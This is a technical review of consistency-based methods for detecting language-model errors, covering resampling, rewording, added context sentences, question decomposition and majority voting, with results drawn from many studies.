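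Their figures also show that a single odd answer is a weaker sign of error than wider disagreement. About 70 of the 99 disagreements were four-to-one splits, and the majority was wrong in about half of them. In the other 30 or so, it was wrong about 80% of the time. These numbers are derived from their results on how many cases remain, and how accurate those are, as the entropy limit is relaxed.

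The strength of the signal depended on the task. The AUROC was 0.680 for mathematics and 0.656 for multiple-choice questions. It was 0.963 for prompts that set a formatting rule, such as writing a sentence without digits, but that figure is misleading. For those prompts, the entropy score was calculated from the results of a program that checked whether each reply obeyed the rule, so it already contained information about correctness that a user would not usually have.

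### Does rewording work better than resampling?

There is a theoretical reason to expect rewording to reveal a model's uncertainty. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, consider a model that always picks its highest-scoring answer, with no randomness. Let *m* be the margin by which answer A outscores answer B on the original question. Rewording shifts this margin by some amount *ε*, and the model still picks A if *m* + *ε* is above zero. If the shifts follow a particular bell-shaped curve (the standard logistic distribution), the share of rewordings that produce A is

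1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

The same formula also converts the margin into the model's own probability for A. With a margin of 2, about 88% of rewordings would produce A, and with a margin of 0.2, about 55% would. A user who sees only the answers could therefore estimate a probability that the provider keeps hidden.

The argument depends on rewordings pushing the margin up and down equally. A rewording that changes the meaning may push it consistently in one direction. Even if the effects balance, the result is the model's confidence in its answer, which can be high when the answer is wrong.

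Yang and colleagues tested the idea on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. Three small models each wrote ten new versions of every question, using one of four methods: replacing words with synonyms, changing the structure, rebuilding the question more freely, or adding detail. The paper mainly compares rewording with a baseline that gives every answer full confidence. This baseline has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition, because right and wrong answers get the same score. Resampling is a more useful comparison. The table shows the results for ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions, with ranges covering the four rewording methods.

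| Model | AUROC, resampling | AUROC, rewording | Accuracy, resampling | Accuracy, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.600 | 0.817–0.847 | 74.6% | 52.5–61.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.602 | 0.626–0.687 | 43.6% | 35.2–39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.753 | 0.697–0.784 | 46.2% | 44.1–45.3% |

For the two smaller models, every rewording method had a higher AUROC than resampling on all three question sets. For Llama-2-13B, only one of the four methods did on each set.

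However, the AUROC rose most where accuracy fell most. A bad rewording can make a model miss a question it would otherwise have got right. The other rewordings may still produce the right answer, so these new errors often come with disagreement and are easy to detect. This can raise the AUROC without making the user any better off. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the options include saliva in the mouth and enzymes in the stomach. The expanded version adds the words "through enzyme secretion", which could steer a model towards the stomach.

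The Brier score accounts for this trade-off because it penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence. The best of the four rewording methods beat resampling on this score in only four of nine combinations of model and question set. Rewording had a higher AUROC than the models' internal probabilities in all nine combinations, but a worse Brier score in seven. For these models, the gain from rewording was therefore smaller than it appears from AUROC alone.

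In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) found the opposite in a larger test with 16 models. They compared resampling and rewording with their own method, which adds a neutral sentence before the question. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Question set | Resampling | Rewording | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
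| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (computer code) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

Rewording scores slightly below resampling on every set, and the paper attributes this to rewordings that change the question's meaning. But on SVAMP, the AUROC for rewording is exactly 0.020 below that for resampling for all 16 models. On SimpleQA, the difference varies from model to model, but for each model it is the same, to within 0.001, on all four of the paper's performance measures. Separate experiments would almost never produce such regular differences, so the rewording figures for these two sets are probably not independent measurements. The results for CommonsenseQA, statistics and biographies vary more naturally, and rewording trails by 0.009 to 0.030, but this is weak evidence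 given the problem elsewhere in the paper.

Neither study settles whether rewording detects errors better than resampling. Yang and colleagues' results favour rewording for two small models from 2023, though it lowered their accuracy, and show little difference between the methods for a third model.

### Adding a neutral sentence

Wu, Jiang and Aragam's own method, cross-contextual consistency, keeps the question unchanged and varies a sentence placed before it. The added sentence must be on the same topic but neither support nor contradict any answer. For a question about which EP (a short record) the singer Rosalía released in 2019, one such sentence is that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. This avoids the main risk of rewording, which is changing the question's meaning.

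The researchers collected 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences, and compared the two sets. When answers either match or do not, their score is in effect

C3 = 1 − ½ Σ (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* is an answer's share among the plain replies, *q* is its share among the replies with an added sentence, and the sum runs over all the different answers. Suppose the model always gives one answer to the plain question, but gives another answer half the time when a sentence is added. The differences are then 0.5 for each answer, and the score is 1 − ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75.

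The score measures whether the added sentence shifts the answers, so it can miss uncertainty that was already there. If a model guesses evenly between two answers with or without the added sentence, *p* and *q* are equal and the score is a perfect 1. A simpler version avoids this by using the probability that a random answer from one set matches a random answer from the other, which is 0.5 for the guessing model. On SimpleQA, this version did nearly as well as the original (AUROC 0.813 compared with 0.823), and both did better than resampling (0.792).

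The advantage over resampling may come partly from collecting more answers. The new method used 60 answers per question, but the paper does not give the number for resampling or rewording. The benefit also varied by model. On SimpleQA, adding a sentence gave a higher AUROC than resampling for ten of the 16 models and a lower one for five. One of the five was GPT-4.1, the strongest OpenAI model in the main test, for which the AUROC was 0.742 with an added sentence and 0.762 with resampling.

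The added sentence does not have to be carefully written. Sentences written by a small open model, Qwen3-8B, gave an AUROC of 0.833 on SimpleQA, and random text from the web gave 0.801. Whether the model's answer survives a distraction therefore seems to matter more than what the distraction is about.

### Declining to answer questions about images

The best-known early test of this idea for images is by Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*. They wanted a vision-language model to decline questions it was likely to get wrong, even if the user had no access to the model's internals. Their method has four steps:

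1. The main model answers a question about an image.
2. A smaller model receives the image and that answer, but not the original question, and writes a new question that should have the same answer.
3. The main model answers the new question.
4. After up to five new questions, the score is the share of replies that match the first answer.

If the score is too low, the system declines to answer. The main models were ALBEF and BLIP, with about 200 million parameters each, and BLIP-2, built on an 11-billion-parameter language model. All are very small or old by current standards.

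Khan and Fu used three sets of questions. VQAv2 contains ordinary questions about photographs, similar to those the models had trained on. OK-VQA contains questions that require knowledge not visible in the picture. AdVQA's questions are adversarial in that people wrote them to make models fail, but nobody tampered with the images or hid anything in the prompts. The results therefore concern unreliable answers and provide little evidence about detecting attacks.

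On the ordinary questions in VQAv2, BLIP could reach almost perfect accuracy by declining the 40% it was least confident about. On the other two sets, about 40% of its answers were still wrong after it declined half the questions. Khan and Fu hoped consistency would help in these harder cases. Their detailed figures for BLIP imply the following error rates.

| Question set | All questions | Questions where all five replies matched the first answer |
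|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | just over 14% | 8–9% |
| OK-VQA | above 45% | 40–45% |
| AdVQA | just over 56% | 50–55% |

More consistent answers were more accurate on all three sets. On ordinary questions, the error rate was more than a third lower when there was full agreement. The link was weakest on the adversarial questions, where even answers that passed all five checks were wrong at least half the time.

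Khan and Fu present the results as a gain in coverage, the share of questions a system can answer at a given error rate. On OK-VQA, at an error rate of 20%, BLIP's coverage was 25% when it used confidence alone and 44% among questions with full agreement. But only about 40% of the questions had full agreement, so 44% of that group is about 18% of all questions, less than the 25% BLIP could answer using confidence alone.

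Confidence also works better than consistency in a direct comparison. BLIP gets 30% wrong when it answers only the 40% of OK-VQA questions it is most confident about, but 40–45% wrong when it answers only the roughly 40% with full agreement across rewordings. Consistency is therefore mainly useful when a provider does not reveal confidence scores, the situation Khan and Fu had in mind. They also show that the two measures select different questions, so a better way of combining them might still help.

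### Why imperfect rewordings still helped

Many of the generated questions were not rewordings. Given a surfing picture and the answer "water", the smaller model wrote "what is the man surfing on?" and "where is the surfboard?". Given the answer "1", it wrote some sensible questions about how many people were in the picture, but also "what is the background?", which "1" cannot answer.

Khan and Fu explain the method's success by analogy with image classifiers. A reliable classifier gives the same result for an input and its near neighbours. Khan and Fu treat the new questions as neighbours of the original, even if some differ from it more than they should.

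A simpler explanation may be that the new questions check whether the first answer fits the picture, which they can do without meaning the same as the original question. If the first answer is right, the picture probably supports other questions with the same answer, and the main model has a good chance of answering them correctly. If it is wrong, the smaller model has to generate a question that fits a false answer. Given the same surfing picture and the answer "unicorns", it generated a question about what type of creatures were in the water with the surfboards. A model that uses the picture to answer this question is unlikely to answer "unicorns".

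Bad questions such as "what is the background?" lower the scores of both right and wrong answers. This adds noise, but the score can still help tell them apart as long as wrong answers lose more matches than right ones.

The explanation also suggests when the method will fail. If the smaller model misreads an image in the same way as the main model, it can write a plausible question that leads to the same wrong answer. Khan and Fu built their question writer from an earlier version of BLIP, so the two models could easily make the same mistakes. A model can also be consistent because it relies little on the picture, as MedGemma-27B was in Sadanandan and Behzadan's X-ray tests.

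### Errors that every version repeats

The main limit of all these methods is that they miss errors that stay the same. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 resampled replies and in its single most likely reply. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between replies, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. A consistency check therefore misses a greater share of the errors in larger models.

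Rewording a question exposes some errors, but many persist. Faghih and colleagues' results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular falsehoods, imply that when GPT-4.1 failed the original question, no rewording produced a correct answer in about 60% of cases, compared with about 69% for Llama-3 8B. Some of these failures would still cause disagreement, because the model may give different wrong answers to different rewordings, so the share of errors where it gives the same wrong answer every time is probably lower.

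Popular falsehoods are a likely source of such errors. A model trained on thousands of copies of the same false claim may repeat it however a user phrases the question. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause but did not test this.

They tested how well various methods detect self-consistent errors compared with errors that varied, using four models and two sets of factual questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

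| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, with a second model added | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how the researchers chose the errors. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible, while a correct answer sometimes varies a little. These errors therefore tend to be rated at least as reliable as correct answers, so the result can fall below 0.5. The other methods' results are more informative, because those methods also did worse even though they do not depend on disagreement. The models' internal activity also seems to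 distinguish these errors less clearly from correct answers.

In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for instability in the reasoning behind identical answers. The model writes five solutions and repeatedly judges which of two is better. If all five reach the same wrong number but their ranking keeps changing, the system can still flag the answer. Combining one version of this ranking score with answer entropy raised the AUROC on MATH-500 by 0.017 to 0.065 across all five models tested. On HotpotQA, where models mainly need to retrieve facts, the combined score did worse than simpler measures of disagreement for the two strongest models.

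Their results also give a rough upper limit on how common repeated errors are in mathematics. They count a question as unreliable if any of the five answers is wrong. When a question has one right answer, any disagreement means at least one answer is wrong, so the only unreliable questions entropy can miss are repeated errors, where all five answers are the same wrong answer. These questions get the same entropy as fully correct ones, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If they make up a share *f* of the unreliable questions, the AUROC can be no higher than 1 − *f*/2. Answer entropy had an AUROC between 0.694 and 0.839 on MATH-500, so repeated errors made up at most 32% to 61% of the unreliable questions, depending on the model.

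A second model may be more useful than more answers from the first, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore fed each answer to a second model and trained another classifier on that model's internal activity. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, adding Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879, and even a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845. Unlike a simple consistency check, this method requires examples already marked right or wrong, and the full version requires access to the internal activity of both models.

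## What does splitting a question into smaller ones add?

Splitting a question into smaller ones can expose some of the errors that appear in the answers to every rewording. The smaller questions have different answers, so the test checks whether those answers are consistent with each other, rather than whether they are the same, as answers to rewordings should be.

Suppose a vision-language model is shown a picture of a street and answers "Yes" to "Is it safe to cross?". It might well answer "Yes" to any rewording too. A tester then asks what colour the pedestrian light is and whether a car is moving, and the model answers "green" and "yes". If crossing is safe only when the light is green and no car is moving, these answers imply "No", which contradicts the model's original answer.

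Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) give a two-step text example in *Operadic consistency*. They asked Cogito v2.1, a reasoning model, who the female star in *Gone with the Wind* is married to. It answered "Clark Gable", her co-star. They then asked the two steps separately. It answered "Vivien Leigh" when asked who the female star is, and named her two husbands, Herbert Holman and Laurence Olivier, when asked who Vivien Leigh is married to. The expected answer was Olivier.

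A model is compositionally consistent on a question if its answer to the whole equals the answer built from its own answers to the parts. For a two-step question, let *p* be the first part, *Q*(_) the rest of the question with a blank in it, and *g* the model's reply. The condition is

*g*(*Q*(*p*)) = *g*(*Q*(*g*(*p*)))

The question "Who is the female star in *Gone with the Wind* married to?" can be split into two, first asking who the star is and then who that person is married to. The single question gives Clark Gable and the split version gives Holman and Olivier, so the model fails the consistency test. As with rewording, a tester does not need the correct answer, and a match does not prove that either answer is right.

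### Early experiments

In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) took about 77,000 questions that require some reasoning about an image, and had crowd workers write simpler questions about what is visible in it. One simpler question for "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" was "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" The researchers tested Pythia, a leading model from 2018, on pairs of main and simpler questions.

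| | Smaller question right | Smaller question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Main question right** | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| **Main question wrong** | 17.4% | 12.8% |

When Pythia got the main question right, it got the smaller one wrong 28% of the time. A model that calls a banana both ripe and green may just have learned that "yes" is the usual answer to such questions. But a wrong answer to the smaller question was only a weak sign that the main answer was wrong. Judging by the table, the main answer was right 74% of the time when the smaller one was right, and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

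Selvaraju and colleagues then trained Pythia to focus on the same regions of the image for the main question and the smaller one. When the model answered the main question correctly, the share of cases where it also answered the smaller one correctly rose from 71.7% to 76.8%. On a balanced set of smaller questions, where guessing the usual answer does not help, the share rose only from 75.7% to 75.8%, so the training may mostly have taught the model which answers are common.

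In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) tested the condition above on 400 arithmetic expressions with numbers up to 999. For (2 × 3) + (6/2), for example, they asked the model for 2 × 3, put its answer back into the expression, and checked whether the final answer stayed the same. An expression counted towards the score only if the model's answer to the smaller part was also correct. The two best models, GPT-4 and the older davinci-003, scored below 50% on arithmetic and below 65% on a second task, translating questions about US geography into a formal query language.

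In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model answered the smaller question correctly but gave a different final answer once that answer was filled in. In the geography task, about 41% of inconsistencies came from a wrong answer to the smaller question.

### Knowing the parts but missing the whole

Press and colleagues named this problem the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of questions where a model gets both steps right when asked them separately but gets the combined question wrong. It confirms that newer models also have this gap.

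Small models still often get each step right but fail the combined question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gave 20 two-step questions to three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Together they got 119 of the 120 single steps right, but each answered only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions correctly, depending on the model and the wording. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research on models' internals, which suggests this happens because a model often retrieves the linking fact, here Denmark, but does not use it in its later layers.

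A model could answer one part of a question correctly by luck. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a fact as known only if the model got it right in every rewording, and also required a correct answer to each smaller question. They asked questions that combine these facts, such as which of two historical events came first. With two facts, Qwen3-8B made no mistakes, Qwen2.5-7B got 12% wrong and DeepHermes-3 got 47% wrong, although these figures rest on only 17 to 25 questions per model. With eight facts, Qwen2.5-7B got 81% wrong. Across all models, about 28% of the failures the researchers reviewed were scoring or formatting problems.

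Recall is only part of the difficulty. Yu and colleagues also put invented facts directly into the prompt, and Qwen2.5-7B still got 32 of 36 combined questions wrong after answering all the smaller ones correctly. Reasoning at length before answering helped much more, and let Qwen3-8B correct 23 of 32 earlier failures. Comparing the answer to a combined question with the answers to its parts is therefore likely to catch more errors when a model answers directly than when it reasons at length first.

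### How errors in the parts add up

Every extra part is another chance to make a mistake. If a model answers each of three independent parts correctly 90% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With ten parts, it is about 35%. Yu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, one of the models they tested, gave stable, correct answers about single facts 78.8% of the time. At that rate, it would give stable, correct answers to both of two independent facts about 62% of the time, and to all of eight about 15% of the time.

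In practice, errors are rarely independent. A blurred picture, for example, may make all three answers wrong. If the three answers were always wrong together, all three would be right 90% of the time instead of 73%.

Compounding errors can cause many false alarms. Suppose the direct answer is also right 90% of the time, independently of the three parts. Then on 24% of questions (0.9 × 0.27) the direct answer will be right and at least one part wrong, while on only 7% (0.1 × 0.73) it will be wrong and every part right. Some wrong parts don't change the conclusion. For example, a model that misreads a red light as green will still conclude that crossing is unsafe if it detects the moving car. Even so, most contradictions in this example could be false alarms.

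In the street picture, the contradiction could have three causes:

- **A faulty part.** The car is parked, and the model wrongly says it is moving.
- **A faulty split.** The car is moving, but away from the crossing, and the rule for combining the answers ignores direction.
- **A faulty whole.** A car is approaching, and the model was wrong to say that crossing is safe.

Bottman and colleagues report a case of a faulty split. They asked Llama-3.3-70B which mythology the birthplace of the ancient Greek sculptor Eutychides belongs to, and it correctly answered "Greek mythology". Asked the first smaller question, it correctly named the birthplace as the city of Sicyon. But the second smaller question, "What is Sicyon a part of?", didn't mention mythology, and the model answered "Corinthia", the surrounding region. All three answers were reasonable, but the check reported a contradiction.

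A further test can sometimes locate the fault. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a model whose direct answers about pictures of coloured blocks often disagreed with its own counts of the blocks. When the researchers gave it those counts as text, it worked out the related answer almost perfectly wherever the counts were correct, so the fault in those cases lay in the direct answer. None of the examples in this section involved an attacker, so a contradiction between the partial answers and the overall answer is not in itself evidence of tampering.

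### What makes a good split?

Xu and colleagues require a split to be sufficient and faithful. A split is sufficient if the answers to the parts are enough to answer the whole question. It is faithful if each part is only about things the image could show and adds no assumptions or outside knowledge. "Is the light green?" is faithful but not sufficient on its own for deciding whether to cross. "Is the driver in a hurry?" is not faithful, because a picture of a car is unlikely to show that.

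Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether the smaller questions were enough to answer the main one by showing workers those questions and their answers but hiding the picture. For 89.3% of the main questions, at least two of three workers answered correctly, compared with 52% when they had neither the picture nor the smaller questions. The researchers did not test whether every smaller question was necessary, because that would mean thinking of every other way to reach the answer.

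A split should also add information. *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (2025) has a model judge whether each smaller question provides information needed for the main one. Without such a check, the smaller questions can simply reword the main one. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a model that split "What sport is being played?" into "What activity are the people doing?" and "What game is this?".

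Some questions are better not split. On 500 questions about images, the self-questioning model corrected 69 of the original model's wrong answers but got 42 wrong that the original had answered correctly. These new errors were mostly on simple questions, such as naming a colour, where an extra step can only add errors.

The wording of the smaller questions also matters. Xu and colleagues tell their question writer to keep these questions independent, to check important features more than once, and to write "long-necked animal" instead of "giraffe". The last rule probably stops a question from suggesting the answer it is meant to test.

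### Who should write the smaller questions?

Language models can usually write good splits. For *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), one author checked how three text-only models split 100 statements about images. Depending on the model, 88 to 96 of the splits were both faithful and complete. The remaining 4 to 12 could produce contradictions even if the model under test made no mistakes.

If the tested model writes the smaller questions itself, they are more likely to match its reasoning, but they may also contain the misunderstanding that caused the error. For example, if its reasoning treats the light as the only thing that matters, its smaller questions will not cover cars. Bottman and colleagues used smaller questions written by people for 12 ordinary models. For five reasoning models, they used a separate model to extract the smaller questions from the tested model's written reasoning,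 and dropped the 5–15% of cases where it found no clear smaller question.

When an attacker may have altered the image, the question writer should not have access to it. If someone has changed the street picture so that a model classifies the road as empty, a writer that uses the picture may never produce a question about cars. Xu and colleagues use a writer that receives only the text of the question, so changes to the pixels cannot affect the questions it produces. However, it cannot adapt to the scene, and may produce a question about a traffic light where there is none. Hiding the image also protects only the questions, because the model that answers them still receives the altered picture.

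### Comparing splitting with rewording and resampling

*Decompose and Compare Consistency* (Yang, Yan and Agrawal, 2024) compared splitting with rewording on three vision-language models and six sets of questions. The question writer did see the image, which is less of a concern when nobody has tampered with the image. The tested model answered the smaller questions, then either that model or a separate text-only model combined the replies into a new answer. If this matched the tested model's direct answer to the original question, the system labelled the direct answer reliable. For comparison, the researchers also asked four rewordings of the original question.

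Because each answer is labelled either "reliable" or "unreliable", their main score amounts to the share of answers labelled wrongly. The first column below, calculated from each model's accuracy, shows what that score would be if the system trusted every answer.

| Model | Trust every answer | Rewording | Splitting, tested model combines | Splitting, separate model combines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
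| LLaVA1.5-7B | 50.1% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 32.4% |
| Idefics2-8B | 40.2% | 36.4% | 30.8% | 34.8% |
| InternVL1.5 | 32.1% | 32.0% | 26.8% | 33.8% |

LLaVA, the weakest model, did better when a separate model combined the replies. In one example, the tested model correctly identified the birds in a picture as geese but still repeated its original wrong answer, while the separate model used the information properly. The two stronger models did better combining their own replies, perhaps because they still had access to the picture.

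For InternVL, rewording was no better than trusting every answer. Splitting was clearly better on average, but nearly all of its advantage over rewording came from MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. On three of the other five sets, rewording did slightly better. The evidence for splitting is more convincing for Idefics2, where splitting beat rewording on five of the six sets.

For text, Bottman and colleagues compared splitting questions with resampling answers on 12 models. Their main comparison puts resampling at a disadvantage because it uses agreement among answers written after step-by-step reasoning to predict whether a short answer, given without reasoning, is correct. Their appendix has a fairer comparison that resamples the short answers. The table shows how much better each score predicts correctness than average accuracy alone (McFadden's pseudo-*R*², where 0 means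 no better).

| Question set | Whole against parts (3 replies) | Resampling (10 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (two-step facts) | 0.179 | 0.141 |
| MuSiQue (two-step, with a passage) | 0.199 | 0.093 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.180 | 0.183 |
| DROP (mostly numbers, with a passage) | 0.089 | 0.152 |

Splitting was clearly better on MuSiQue and clearly worse on DROP, but it used less than a third as many replies. On the five reasoning models, it predicted correctness less well than three resampled answers did (0.128 against 0.174). The two scores were only weakly correlated there (0.39), and using both raised the figure from 0.174 to 0.226. Splitting therefore seems to find some errors that resampling misses, although using both takes six replies instead of three. Bottman and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, such as GPT-5.

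### Which repeated errors can splitting catch?

Splitting a question can catch a repeated error when the model has the relevant facts but does not use them. The Clark Gable answer is probably an example. His name appears with Vivien Leigh's in many texts about the film, so any rewording that mentions *Gone with the Wind* may prompt the model to give his name. The last smaller question mentions only Vivien Leigh, which weakens the association and lets the model use its information about her marriages.

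Splitting a question cannot catch an error that also affects one of the smaller questions. If the model wrongly treated Clark Gable as Vivien Leigh's husband, it would give his name whether it answered the original question directly or through the smaller ones. Similarly, if a vision-language model does not detect the approaching car, it will answer that no car is moving and that crossing is safe.

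Splitting a question can also leave its difficult step unchanged. Bottman and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B which place gets the most rain where Sandy High School is, and it answered "Coastal mountains". Asked the smaller questions, it correctly placed the school in Oregon, then gave the same answer for Oregon. This answer was too vague, since the expected one was the Coast Range. The split had changed only the easy part of the question, which was locating the school.

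Some questions have no useful parts. If a model answers that Marie Curie was born in France, it is missing a single fact, and no smaller question would supply it.

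## When does a majority vote over rewordings give a better answer?

A majority vote discards the less common answers, so it helps when a model answers a question correctly in most wordings and does harm when only a few wordings produce the right answer. Over a whole test set, the gains and losses can largely cancel out. Faghih and colleagues compared votes over rewordings with answers to the original question, for 13 models on four question sets. The vote was more accurate in eight of the 52 comparisons, equally accurate in five and less accurate in 39. The differences ranged from a gain of 3.8 points to a loss of 4.7.

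### The jury theorem

The basic mathematics comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century French result about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its assumptions. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, and that chance must be above one half. The voters must also be independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

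If five independent voters are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The terms correspond to exactly three, four and five correct votes. The 10, for example, is the number of ways to choose which three of the five voters are correct.

| Each voter is right | The majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
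| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 |

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread out. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of answers grows, the vote settles on a wrong answer if the model gives it more often than the right one. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from fact-checking, where GPT-3.5 had to choose between four verdicts on a claim. It gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large enough vote would always be wrong. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong verdicts, each would have received 22%, and the correct verdict would have won.

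### Why average accuracy is misleading

Voting may not help a model that is right 62% of the time, because the jury theorem applies to each question separately and some questions are much harder for a model than others. For example, a model would average 62% if it answered correctly in nine wordings out of ten for 60% of questions, but in only two out of ten for the other 40%.

| Questions | Share | Right in a random wording | Right after a five-way vote |
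|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 60% | 0.90 | 0.991 |
| Hard for the model | 40% | 0.20 | 0.058 |
| All | 100% | 0.62 | 0.618 |

If every answer were independently right with probability 0.62, the majority vote would be right with probability 0.72. Instead, the vote leaves accuracy almost unchanged. It mainly makes the model give its usual answer more often, which makes it more reliable on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

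The answers to one question share its difficulty, so across the whole set they are correlated. In this example the correlation is about 0.5. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated ones is worth, judged by how much the share of right votes varies:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

where *n* is the number of votes and *γ* the correlation between them. With *γ* = 0.5, five votes are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Even with *γ* = 0.1, a thousand votes are worth only about ten.

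The size of the winning margin is also less informative than the theorem implies. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), if each voter is right with probability *p*, a majority that wins by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*). For voters who are right 70% of the time, a four-to-one majority should be right 93% of the time. In Arana and colleagues' experiment with resampled answers, such majorities were wrong about half the time. Split votes came mostly from questions that were hard for the models, where each answer was much less likely to be right than average.

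Accuracy can even rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose 60% of questions are easy, with a probability *p*₁ = 0.85 of a right answer, and the rest are hard, with *p*₂ = 0.4. One answer is right 67.0% of the time, a vote of three 70.4%, a vote of five 71.1% and a vote of seven 70.9%. With enough votes, accuracy falls to 60%, because the model gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. For two-option questions like these, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of votes as

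*K* = 2 ln[ (*α*/(1 − *α*)) × (2*p*₁ − 1)/(1 − 2*p*₂) ] / ln[ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) ]

where *α* is the share of easy questions. Here *K* is about 5.2, so five votes are best. They observed the same rise and fall when GPT-3.5 checked 500 claims with between 2 and 1,000 answers per claim.

A tester can check whether voting is worthwhile by asking a model each question only twice. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) does this with a sample of two-option questions whose right answers are known. A vote of three is sure to beat a single answer if the share of questions with exactly one right reply is more than twice the share with two wrong replies. The method also works for rewordings, as long as each call picks its wording at random from the same pool. In the 60–40 example above, exactly one reply would be right for 23.6% of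 questions and both would be wrong for 26.2%, so a vote of three is not guaranteed to do better.

### Votes over rewordings in practice

Faghih and colleagues' results match what the theorem predicts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all 13 models were right on more than half of the wordings on average, and the vote beat this average by 2 to 5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, every model was right less than half the time, and the vote did worse than the average for 11 of the 13.

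Even on GSM8K, the vote rarely beat the original wording, because the rewordings were harder for the models. Rewording lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 4.3 points, and voting raised it again to 0.4 points below its accuracy on the original problems. For someone who types a question in their own words, the average accuracy across rewordings is probably a fairer baseline than accuracy on the original, because they have no carefully edited version to use instead.

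The study may make voting look worse than it is, because on the factual questions the researchers took the majority vote over grades (correct or incorrect) rather than over the answers themselves. If two of five answers are "Paris", which is right, and the other three are "Rome", "Madrid" and "Vienna", the majority grade is "incorrect", although "Paris" is the most common answer.

Some rewordings had also changed the meaning. When the researchers kept only GSM8K rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted, the vote beat the original wording for seven of the 13 models, up from two. The improvements were about two points or less for all but GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen-3 model.

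Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, had more success by combining rewording with resampling. In their most striking example, GPT-3.5 solved a maths problem in 5% of attempts with the original wording and in 100% after it was reworded. But the effect of rewording is unpredictable. In their tests, 11.7% of rewordings raised the success rate by more than 25 percentage points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25 points.

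They therefore spread the model's attempts over several rewordings. GPT-3.5 always made 40 attempts per problem, so any gain had to come from the variety of wordings rather than extra answers. The table shows the accuracy of the vote.

| Wordings used | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) | MATH | MMLU (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 76.3% | 66.9% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| One rewording | 72.2% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 48.4% |
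| Eight rewordings | 79.3% | 68.1% | 59.5% | 55.6% |

A single rewording did worse than the original question on all four sets, but a majority vote over eight rewordings did slightly better. No set had more than 300 problems, so each gain could be due to chance, although the vote did better on all four.

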